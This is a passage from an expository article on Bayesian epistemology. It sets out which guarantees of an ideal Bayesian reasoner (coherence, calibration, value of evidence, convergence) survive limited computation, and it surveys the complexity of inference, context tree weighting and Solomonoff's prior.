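# Heuristic approximations to Bayesian inference: which guarantees survive limited computation

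## What is an ideal Bayesian reasoner guaranteed?

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief in which a person believes a statement to some degree, called a *credence*, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An ideal Bayesian reasoner has credences that obey the axioms of probability, and it uses Bayes' rule to revise them when it gets new evidence. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proved several *guarantees* for such a reasoner. No bookmaker can lead it into a sure loss, it expects its forecasts to match observed frequencies, it gains on average from free evidence, and under stated conditions it converges on the truth.

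The proofs assume that the reasoner computes its credences exactly. People and computers usually cannot, so they use *heuristic approximations*, procedures that replace the exact calculation with one that needs less computation, whether or not anyone can bound the error. How far each guarantee still holds for a reasoner that uses them depends on what the guarantee covers and what conditions it requires.

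### Credences and Bayes' rule

Credences are *coherent* when they obey the axioms of probability across all statements at once. None may be negative, a statement that must be true gets credence 1, and when two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds equals the sum of their separate credences. The credences a reasoner holds before taking a piece of evidence into account are its *prior*, and those it holds afterwards are its *posterior*. Bayes' rule gives the posterior credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

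P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior credence in H, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. The denominator P(E) is the sum, over H and its rivals, of each hypothesis's prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation as setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

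In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive for people with the disease than for people without it. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy. Then of 100,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, as do 8,991 of the 99,900 without it. Someone who tests positive should therefore have a credence of 90/9,081, or about 1%, that they have the disease.

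Updating on the result of one test is easy. Neyman points out that with five tests, the reasoner must also know how the tests depend on one another, because a false positive on one may make a false positive on another more likely. Five yes-or-no tests have 32 possible patterns of results, and thirty have more than a billion. *Exact inference* means computing, without error, the posterior that the prior and the evidence imply. In general, no known method does this in a reasonable time.

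The guarantees of exact inference differ in strength. Some hold in every case. Others hold on average, usually weighted by the reasoner's own credences, so a particular case can still go badly. A third group holds only in the limit, as evidence accumulates, with no bound on how long the benefit takes to appear.

### Guarantees that hold in every case

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to more than 1. She will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and loses $5 either way, because exactly one of the bets pays out.

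Any violation of the probability axioms allows a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The converse matters more here. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that coherent credences never allow such a set, provided the bookmaker is limited to a finite number of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* cautions that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her, and that anyone who takes the other side of the same bets is certain to win. Coherence's protection against sure loss is therefore worth less to a reasoner whom nobody is trying to exploit.

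*Accuracy dominance* is a counterpart that doesn't involve money. One set of credences dominates another if it is closer to the truth in every possible world. Take the credences 0.75 and 0.30 again and score them by squared distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If the statement is true, the penalty is 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.1525, and if it is false, 0.75² + 0.70² = 1.0525. The coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 has lower penalties in both worlds, 0.15125 and 1.05125, so the person could have known that other credences were more accurate without learning anything about the statement. Coherent credences are never dominated. This result holds for a broad class of scoring methods that vary smoothly, add up over statements and give a coherent reasoner no reason to report anything but its real credence.

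Another such penalty is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 80% has a log loss of 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. One who gives rain a probability of zero has an infinite log loss if it rains. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is correct. If the chance of rain is 80% every day, a forecaster who always says 80% has an average log loss of 0.72 bits a day, and one who always says 50% has a log loss of exactly 1 bit, so the KL divergence is 0.28 bits. The measure is not symmetric, since it is 0.32 bits when the chance is 50% and the forecast is 80%.

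The ideal reasoner has a guarantee about its log loss that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. Suppose it spreads its prior over several hypotheses and forecasts each outcome with the average of their forecasts, weighted by its current credences. Its total log loss then exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most minus the logarithm of the prior it gave to that hypothesis. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/8, the excess is at most 3 bits, however many outcomes there are. Excess loss relative to a stated benchmark is called *regret*. The bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true, but if they all forecast badly, the reasoner may too.

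### Guarantees that hold on average

An ideal reasoner's expectation of its future credence equals its present credence. A reasoner that expects, on average, to be more confident tomorrow should therefore be more confident already. In the disease example, a person about to take the test has a 9.1% chance of a positive result, which would raise her credence in being ill to about 1%, and a 90.9% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to about 0.01%. The weighted average is 0.1%, her starting credence. The equality requires a reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule and never forgets. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson credits the general statement to the economist Robin Hanson.

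An ideal Bayesian reasoner cannot expect evidence to push a credence in a particular direction, but can expect it to help. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision (utility is a numerical measure of how much the person values an outcome). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, Frank Ramsey had left one in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage had included a proof in a 1954 book.

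Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example that shows why the result is not obvious. The weather is sunny, windy or rainy, and a person gives each a credence of one third. Staying in is worth 8 units whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if windy and 1 if rainy, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes. If it is windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got by staying in, so true evidence has made her worse off. But before she learns whether it is raining, she has a two-thirds chance of learning that it is dry and going out, which is worth 10 on average, and a one-third chance of learning that it is raining and staying in, which is worth 8. Her expected payoff is therefore about 9.3, more than the 8 she would get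 by deciding at once.

The proof compares choosing before and after seeing the evidence. A person who chooses now must pick one option for all the possible pieces of evidence, so they can do no better than the option with the highest expected utility overall. A person who learns first can pick the best option for each piece of evidence, so their expected utility is never lower. It is strictly higher whenever there is some chance that the evidence would make the original choice a mistake.

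Good's theorem requires the person to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. The possible pieces of evidence must also be true and form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each possible world. Pettigrew shows what can happen when they don't form a partition. In the example, four equally likely worlds are numbered 1 to 4 around a circle, and the evidence in each world excludes only the world opposite. A bet on "odd" or on "even" wins 4 units or loses 6, and the person may decline both, which she does before learning anything. In world 1 she learns that the world is 4, 1 or 2, so her credence in "even" rises to two thirds and the bet on "even" looks favourable. She takes it and loses 6 units, and by symmetry she loses the same amount in each of the other three worlds.

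Good's theorem also requires that learning not change the value of the options. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would spoil the novel by finding out who the villain is. In another case, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she predicts a person will choose without help. The person can expect to win the dollar by choosing unaided, but only 90 cents on average by following a tip that is 90% reliable. In such cases the theorem can fail even for a reasoner who calculates perfectly. When its conditions do hold, a parallel result that Pettigrew attributes to Graham Oddie shows that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's credences.

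### Guarantees that hold in the limit

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events to which she gives credence p happen in a fraction p of cases, so that it rains on 30% of the days for which she said 30%. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated in the long run. The test days can be selected by any rule that uses only what she knew the day before, such as taking all the days for which she gave rain a chance of about 30%. If the rule selects infinitely many days, she must be certain that the gap between her average forecast and the actual proportion of rainy days among them will shrink to zero.

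The theorem assumes a forecaster who fixes one prior at the start, remembers everything, and learns how each earlier forecast turned out. The result is much weaker without that feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, in that case, a forecaster who regards events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if she also regards them as independent.

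A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated but may turn out not to be. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on Dawid's paper, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. That person is coherent but will soon be wrong. Dawid took the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. If 80% of daily temperatures turn out above a forecaster's median forecasts, she has good reason to suspect her method, but coherence requires her to attribute the whole run to chance. Kadane replied that her prior already contained her response to every possible run of weather, so nothing in the record should make her change it. Dawid had wondered whether a coherent prior could correct its own miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

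Real calibration follows if the forecaster's model includes the process that generates the data and her prior leaves no part of the model out. In Dawid's example of a wrong model, a forecaster assumes that days are independent, with an unknown but constant chance of rain, and after r rainy days out of n she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). If rainy days in fact tend to follow one another, her forecasts settle on the right overall frequency and pass the simple test, but they fail when the test is restricted to days that come after rain.

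Joseph Doob proved the best-known theorem on convergence to the truth in 1949. In this theorem, each hypothesis is a value of some unknown quantity, such as a coin's chance of heads. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same source and that no two values imply the same probabilities for the data (Miller, 2018, *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*). Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true value as data accumulate, unless the truth lies in a set of values to which the prior gave probability zero.

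How much this exception matters depends on the prior. A reasoner who starts out certain that a coin is fair satisfies the theorem but will never learn that the coin is biased. Miller answers that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptional set negligible when there are finitely many unknowns, but concedes that the theorem does not establish whether learning succeeds at any particular value. With infinitely many unknowns, the set on which learning fails can be very large even for a prior that looks sensible. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) recounts that statisticians therefore looked for conditions that guarantee convergence at a given true value.

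In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a condition under which two reasoners, with priors P and Q, come to agree as they see the same unending stream of data. If P gives positive probability to everything to which Q does, then the holder of Q is certain in advance that the forecasts from P will get arbitrarily close to those from Q, about the whole future at once. If Q is the process that generates the data, the holder of P eventually predicts accurately. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show in *Merging and testing opinions* that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

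The condition for a reasoner's opinions to merge with the truth is also stricter than it looks. A reasoner who spreads her prior smoothly over every possible bias of a coin gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly one half. If the coin is fair, her forecasts for the next toss still approach one half, but her opinions about the infinite future never merge with the truth. They would merge if her prior had given even 1% credence to the coin being exactly fair.

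Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem guarantees agreement without unlimited data, but under different assumptions. Two reasoners start from the same prior and then see different evidence. If each knows the other's credence in some statement, knows that the other knows, and so on without end, the two credences must always be equal, even if neither knows what the other has seen. Aaronson shows how far this is from ordinary conversation. Suppose Bob puts the chance of some event at 5% and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both are ideal and share a prior, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob's estimate, on average, all the way to 90%. Most criticism of the theorem concerns the assumption of a common prior.

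### What the proofs take for granted

All these results assume exact computation. If a state of the world consists of n yes-or-no facts, a prior must cover 2ⁿ states. Aaronson uses the example of n = 10,000, for which that number has more than 3,000 digits. Kadane similarly objected that, to write down the prior in Dawid's calibration theorem, a weather forecaster would have to list every future discovery in meteorology and decide now how she would respond to it.

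Coherence also requires *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and so has probability 1. No general procedure exists for deciding whether a statement is a logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a historical example of reasoning that doesn't meet this requirement. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity implied a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and he became more confident in the theory. He had made no new observation, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover learning from a calculation alone. An ideal reasoner would have seen the implication at once. The Dutch book argument has the same problem. Someone who can't tell whether a complicated formula is logically true or logically false may reasonably hold a credence of one half, but any bookmaker who has done the proof can take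 money from her.

The guarantees differ more in what they require of the prior's content. Immunity to Dutch books and to accuracy dominance requires only coherence. The log-loss bound covers only hypotheses with a positive prior, and it weakens as that prior shrinks. Doob's theorem, the merging of opinions and real calibration all require a prior that does not exclude the truth. Good's theorem does not require this, but its averages use the reasoner's own credences, so a person with badly mistaken credences can expect to gain from evidence that will in fact mislead her.

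An approximation that loses a strong guarantee often keeps a weaker kind. A procedure with random errors can be right on average yet give incoherent answers on any single run, and a procedure that improves with running time may match the ideal reasoner only in the limit.

### The main families of approximation

A reasoner can save computation by restricting the prior to hypotheses that a computer can evaluate and applying Bayes' rule to those. Sampling methods estimate the posterior from a limited number of random draws. Variational methods replace it with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions, usually measuring closeness by KL divergence. Market-style algorithms, designed for a reasoner that has not worked out all of logic, treat credences in mathematical statements as prices and set them so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits at bounded risk.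 Heuristic estimators treat quantities as independent until someone supplies an argument that connects them. A reasoner following a calibration rule aims only for forecasts that match the observed frequencies on a chosen set of tests, without trying to compute the posterior. Simple rules of thumb discard most of the evidence, and their defenders argue that in some environments this does little harm to predictions or even improves them.

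## How hard is it to compute or approximate a posterior?

The direct way to compute a posterior over n yes-or-no variables is to go through all 2ⁿ of their possible states, so each extra variable doubles the work. A computer that handled a billion states a second would take about a second for 30 variables, but about 40 trillion years for 100. Some priors can't be computed at all, but this difficulty arises even when every number in the problem is a simple fraction.

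Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Listing all the states takes far longer. For some problems a faster method avoids the list, but there is strong reason to think that no such method works in general.

### Exact inference

A table of 2ⁿ probabilities would be too long to write down, so researchers usually study inference in *Bayesian networks*, which describe a distribution compactly. A network is a diagram with arrows to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state. If each of 100 yes-or-no variables has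 at most three parents, 800 numbers are enough to describe the whole distribution.

Computing a posterior can take a long time even when the model has a short description. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

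Cooper's result holds because a network can encode *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, uses the formula "not (x₁ or x₂), and not x₃". In the network, each x is a variable without parents that is true with probability one half. Each "or", "and" and "not" is a further variable, whose parents are the parts of the formula it applies to and whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. The last of these variables represents the whole formula, and its probability of being true is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Here that is 1/8, because only the assignment that makes all three x's false satisfies it.

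A formula has a solution exactly when this probability is above zero, so a fast algorithm for exact inference would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly. It could even count the solutions, which computer scientists believe is much harder than finding out whether any exist. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that finding the most probable explanation of the evidence is NP-hard too, even if we don't need to know its probability and the length of the network's description grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

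### Approximate inference

An estimate has an *absolute* error of at most ε if it lies within ε of the true probability, and a *relative* error of at most ε if it lies within a factor of 1 + ε of it. When the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only one in a million, but it is not within any finite factor of the true probability.

Absolute approximation is easy for a probability that is not conditional on evidence. A computer can run the network forwards many times, drawing a random value for each variable after its parents, and report how often the event occurred. By a standard inequality, 50,000 runs give an estimate within 0.01 of the truth with probability at least 95%, however many variables there are. Relative approximation is NP-hard even for these unconditional probabilities, whatever error factor is allowed. A satisfiable formula with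 100 variables may be true with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while an unsatisfiable one has probability zero. A relative estimate must be positive in the first case and zero in the second, so an algorithm that produced such estimates could decide whether any formula is satisfiable.

A posterior is a conditional probability, and conditioning makes absolute approximation hard as well. *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (Dagum and Luby, 1993) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate conditional probabilities in every network to within any fixed error below one half. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most one half. The result holds even with a single piece of evidence and at most three parents for each variable. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that a fast randomised algorithm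 that achieved such an estimate with high probability would give fast randomised solutions to every problem in NP, which researchers also think is impossible.

A small addition to the satisfiability network shows why evidence matters so much. Suppose an alarm goes off if the formula is true or if an independent fluke with probability 2⁻²ⁿ occurs, and the alarm is observed to go off. If the formula has no solution, only the fluke can have set off the alarm, so the posterior probability that the formula is true is zero. If it has at least one solution, its prior probability of being true is at least 2⁻ⁿ, far above that of the fluke, so the posterior is close to 1. In the three-variable example, the fluke has a probability of 1/64 and the posterior is about 0.90. With 100 variables and at least one solution, the posterior would be within 10⁻³⁰ of 1. Before the alarm, the probability that the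 formula is true could differ between the two cases by as little as 2⁻ⁿ, and conditioning on an improbable event increases that difference to almost 1.

*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) shows that it is also NP-hard to replace the whole distribution with a similar one that makes later queries easier. This holds if the replacement must allow fast calculation of the probabilities of its variables and must give every event a probability that differs from the original by less than 0.25.

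### Restrictions that help

The network for a logical formula needs probabilities of zero and one, because the inputs to "and" and "or" fully determine the output. Dagum and Luby (1997) found in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* that approximation can be tractable without such extreme probabilities. Their condition limits how far a variable's parents can change its probabilities. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across all combinations of the parents' values, and the largest ratio between the two, over all values of all variables, is the network's *local variance bound*. In the earlier medical example, a positive test has a probability of 90% for the sick and 9% for the healthy, a ratio of 10. A negative test has a ratio of about 9, so the bound is 10. If healthy people never tested positive, the bound would be infinite. A small probability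 doesn't raise the bound by itself. The disease, for example, affects only 0.1% of people, but it has no parents in the network, so its ratio is 1.

When the bound is modest, a randomised algorithm can estimate posteriors to within a small relative error in polynomial time. Kwisthout adds that the number of observed variables must also be limited, because many weak pieces of evidence can together shift the odds as much as one decisive piece. For example, twenty independent tests, each with a ratio of 10, can shift the odds by a factor of 10²⁰. Only the observed and queried variables need to satisfy the bound. This exception applies only to approximation, since exact inference remains intractable even when all the probabilities in the tables are close to one half.

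Absolute approximation is also tractable when the evidence's prior probability is not too small. A computer can simulate the network and discard every run that contradicts the evidence. About one run in a hundred remains if that probability is 1%, but practically none remain if it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, found another tractable class, which can include networks with rare evidence. For each unobserved variable, they compute a ratio that measures how strongly its unobserved parents affect it. They call the product of these ratios the dependence value, and their algorithm's running time grows with its fourth power. The algorithm is therefore fast only when the dependence value is small. This is a demanding condition, because a hundred ratios of 1.05 multiply to about 130, but a hundred ratios of 2 multiply to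 2¹⁰⁰. Extra observations can lower the product, since a parent whose value is known no longer counts. Exact inference stays NP-hard in this class, so here approximation turns an intractable problem into a tractable one.

The most important restriction for exact inference is on the network's *treewidth*, which is low when connections are local and high when they run across the whole network. Exact inference is tractable if the treewidth is small and each variable has few possible values. According to Kwisthout, estimating posteriors remains intractable even when the permitted error, the number of parents and the number of observed variables are all fixed at once.

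### Choosing an action without computing the posterior

A reasoner who has to act may need to know only the best action under the posterior, not the posterior itself. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that finding this action can be just as hard, even in a very small decision problem where the states, actions, payoffs and prior are fixed and known. The reasoner receives a signal and a full description of the circuit of logic gates that produced it from the true state and some random bits. An investor is in a similar position if she knows how a firm's accounts and auditors turn its real condition into a published report.

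Simulating signals from such a circuit is quick, but Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observed signal given each state. If the circuit uses r random bits, computing this probability may require counting how many of the 2ʳ strings produce that signal. In Liu's model, a decision rule takes the circuit and the signal as input and returns an action. The rule is tractable if its running time is polynomial in the combined length of these inputs.

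Liu's first theorem shows that, if P ≠ PP, a tractable rule can always return the best action only when one action is best in every state. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Because NP lies inside PP, P ≠ PP is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP. Suppose a reasoner must bet on one of two equally likely states, and the right bet pays 2 while the wrong one pays 1. Neither bet is best in both states, so under this assumption no tractable rule always returns the best action.

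To prove the theorem, Liu turns a formula into a circuit with only two possible signals. In the betting example, the circuit can be built so that one signal leaves the reasoner with a credence in A of 0.4 + 0.2z, where z is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Betting on A is then best exactly when z is more than one half. With 100 variables, z can differ from one half by as little as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the rule would have to detect that difference.

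When the bets are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing, so it seems natural to ask only for a good action. Liu's second theorem is about rules that earn at least some fraction c of the best expected payoff after every signal. In the example, a reasoner who ignores the signal and always bets on A is guaranteed at least half the best payoff, because she gets at least 1 and can't get more than 2. If P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic rule can guarantee more than half.

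To prove this for the example, suppose a tractable rule did guarantee 51% of the best payoff. Given two formulas, we can build a circuit that draws a random assignment and outputs "hit" if the state is A and the assignment satisfies the first formula, or if the state is B and the assignment satisfies the second. Otherwise it outputs "miss". If only the first formula has a solution, a hit means the state is A, and betting on B would earn half of the best payoff. So if the rule bets on B after a hit, the first formula cannot be the only one with a solution, and we can safely discard it. If the rule bets on A, we can safely discard the second.

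This rule is enough to solve any satisfiability problem. Setting a formula's first variable to true and then to false gives two shorter formulas, and the rule determines which one to discard. If the formula has 100 variables, repeating this step 100 times leaves a single assignment, which is a solution if the formula has one.

A reasoner who chooses her bet by tossing a coin does better than one who always bets on A, because she expects 1.5 in either state, which is three quarters of the maximum. Liu shows that, under an assumption close to P ≠ NP, randomised rules cannot beat this benchmark either.

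The third and fourth theorems concern rules that need only do well on average over all the signals that might arrive. In the example, someone who ignores the signal earns 1.5 on average and someone who knew the state would earn 2, so ignoring the signal again earns three quarters of the best possible average. Liu's third theorem is that no tractable deterministic rule can guarantee a larger fraction. The fourth extends this to randomised rules that need to reach the target only with some fixed probability. Both assume BPP ≠ SZK, which implies that no fast randomised algorithm can determine whether two circuits with random outputs produce nearly the same distribution or very different ones. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but Liu points out that several cryptographic systems depend on it.

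In the argument, the signal comes from the first circuit in state A and from the second in state B. If the circuits' outputs hardly overlap, the signal reveals the state, the best average payoff is close to 2, and a rule that guaranteed 80% of the best payoff would earn at least about 1.6. If the outputs are nearly the same, no rule can earn much more than 1.5. Simulating the rule and averaging its payoffs would therefore tell the two cases apart.

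These last hard cases spread their probability over an enormous number of possible signals. Liu shows that when the number of signals is limited, the reasoner can get close to the best average payoff by simulating the circuit many times in each state, counting how often each signal appears, and treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With ten possible signals, Liu's formula implies that about 1,900 simulations of each state are enough, in the betting example, to earn 90% of the best average payoff with 95% probability. With a thousand signals, about 124,000 are enough. The method cannot guarantee good choices after every signal, because a signal may be so rare that it never appears in the simulations. It is an open question whether a deterministic rule could match the method's average performance.

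According to Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers expected utility. The theorem depends on the reasoner picking the best option for each possible piece of evidence, which Liu proves is intractable. A reasoner with limited computation can always avoid being harmed by evidence by ignoring it, but she has no general guarantee of doing better than that.

### Worst cases and typical cases

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm succeeds on every input, but not how often the hard inputs occur. Cognitive scientists have argued about what follows from this, because they have had considerable success in modelling vision, language and movement as Bayesian inference. Many respond to the objection that such inference is intractable by saying that the brain only approximates it.

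Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone does not make a model tractable. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation of some observations. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard. Even finding one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold is NP-hard, for any threshold between 0 and 1.

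The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater had already replied to this sort of argument in 1998, writing that even if no algorithm is tractable, fairly reliable heuristics may often solve the problem or come close enough to be useful. They also suggested that evolution or long learning might have done much of the computation in advance, just as birds fly without calculating aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, object that people constantly deal with sentences and situations nobody has met before, so evolution cannot have stored all the answers. They also argue that a heuristic with no bound on its error computes something other than the Bayesian answer, and that a theory of the mind should specify what it computes.

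Neither side denies that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that the algorithms succeed because their inputs come from a restricted set of problems for which the computation is tractable, and they want modellers to identify that set. Van Rooij and colleagues adapt the comparison with birds, arguing that because birds fly well in normal weather but not in an extreme storm, an account of how they fly has to include the weather as well as the wings.

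Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describe how a modeller should support a claim that an approximation is tractable. The modeller should first define "approximate", which could mean finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, that resembles the best one, or that is likely to be the best one. If the approximation is still NP-hard, the modeller should name features of the problem believed to be limited in real situations, prove that limiting them makes the approximation tractable, and give evidence that they are in fact limited.

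Kwisthout and van Rooij illustrate this with the search for the explanation that is most probable under more settings of the unobserved background variables than any other. An algorithm can draw a few settings at random, find the best explanation for each, and take a majority vote. This is fast and reliable if the network has low treewidth, its variables have few values, and the background settings seldom change which explanation is best. They argue that human beliefs have low treewidth, citing evidence from machine learning that limiting treewidth keeps a network from fitting accidental patterns in its data. This evidence makes the assumption plausible, but it does not come from measuring anyone's beliefs.

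Oaksford and Chater's reply defends the use of heuristics well, but it gives less support to claims that heuristics come with guarantees. Past success is evidence about problems like those already encountered, while a guarantee requires a proof that specifies which problems it covers. This difference matters most when someone else chooses the problems. Liu suggests that a sender might deliberately make information hard for a receiver with limited computing power to extract. Such a receiver could not count on hard cases being rare.

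## Can a reasoner with a restricted, computable prior still learn the truth?

A reasoner can save computation by applying Bayes' rule exactly, but to fewer hypotheses. A forecaster might consider only a few hundred weather models and give every other possibility a credence of zero. Within that set she is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so she is still immune to Dutch books and still expects free evidence to help her. Whether she learns the truth depends on what the set contains.

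### A loss bound for any data

The bound on log loss survives too, and its proof is short. Suppose hypothesis i has prior weight w(i) and gives a whole sequence of outcomes x the probability Pᵢ(x). The reasoner's own probability for the sequence is the weighted average, or *mixture*:

M(x) = w(1)P₁(x) + w(2)P₂(x) + …

Her forecast for each outcome is the mixture's probability for the sequence including that outcome, divided by its probability for the sequence so far. When we multiply all her forecasts together, everything cancels except M(x), so her total log loss is −log M(x). No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any one of them, w(i)Pᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives:

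−log M(x) ≤ −log Pᵢ(x) + log(1/w(i))

The left side is the reasoner's total loss. The right side contains the total loss of hypothesis i and a constant that depends only on i's prior weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof, which assumes nothing about what produced the outcomes.

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the constant is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Over 10,000 forecasts, that is an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per forecast. Using about a million hypotheses raises the constant only to 20 bits, but updating them one by one takes a thousand times as much work. Computation therefore usually limits the number of hypotheses more than the loss bound does.

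If one of the 1,024 hypotheses is true, the bound also limits how often she can forecast badly. Her expected extra loss relative to the true hypothesis is the expected sum of the KL divergences between its forecasts and hers, and this can't exceed 10 bits however long the sequence is. So on average, at most 100 of her forecasts can have a KL divergence of 0.1 bits or more.

### Context tree weighting

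A computer can calculate the exact mixture over some very large sets of hypotheses without going through the hypotheses one by one. The best-known example is *context tree weighting*, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995 as a data compression method. It forecasts a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, such as wet and dry days.

Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how much of the recent past matters. One tree might assign one chance of rain after a wet day, another if yesterday was dry but the day before was wet, and a third if both days were dry. The number of possible trees grows extremely fast with the number of days they can look back. In *Context Tree Switching*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) count 5 trees that look back at most two days, 26 for three days, 677 for four and 458,330 for five. For six days there are about 210 billion.

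The algorithm keeps a separate record for each *context*, meaning a particular recent history. If a context has come before r wet days and d dry ones, its basic forecast gives rain a chance of (r + ½)/(r + d + 1). This is the exact Bayesian forecast for a chance that is constant but unknown, under a particular smooth prior. The algorithm then combines the records, starting with the longest histories:

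P(c) = ½ K(c) + ½ P(c after a wet day) × P(c after a dry day)

Here P(c) is the mixture's probability for all the outcomes seen in context c, and K(c) is the probability that the basic forecasts assign to them. The first term covers the case in which looking further back makes no difference, and the second covers the case in which it does, splitting the context by the weather one day earlier. At the maximum depth the context is not split further, so P(c) equals K(c).

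The multiplication replaces a very long sum. A five-day tree either ignores the past or splits on yesterday's weather and attaches one of the 677 four-day trees to each branch, which gives 1 + 677² = 458,330 trees. Multiplying one sum of 677 terms by another gives the sum of all 677² products without computing each product separately. Each new day changes only six records, one for each length of history from zero to five days. The total work is proportional to the number of days times the maximum depth.

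The loss bound applies to this mixture as to any other. The example tree with three contexts has a prior weight of 1/32, because it takes two decisions to look further back and three to stop, each with probability one half. This weight adds 5 bits to the bound, and learning the three unknown chances adds at most about 18 more over 3,000 days. The algorithm's total loss is therefore at most about 23 bits above that of a forecaster who had the right tree from the start and the three chances that best fit the data. If a tree of this kind generates the data, no method has a noticeably lower average excess loss in the long run.

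The method fails on patterns that need a longer memory. If it rains exactly every tenth day, a tree that looks back five days can't tell when the next wet day will come. The method will keep losing a fraction of a bit a day, while a forecaster who knows the rule loses nothing.

### Solomonoff's prior and Putnam's argument

In 1964, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every pattern a computer could generate. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each can have a positive prior weight. The prior favours short programs. If a program L bits long has weight 2⁻ᴸ, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most L bits, though L depends on the programming language. A reasoner with this prior would converge, with probability one, on the right forecasts for any process that a computer could simulate.

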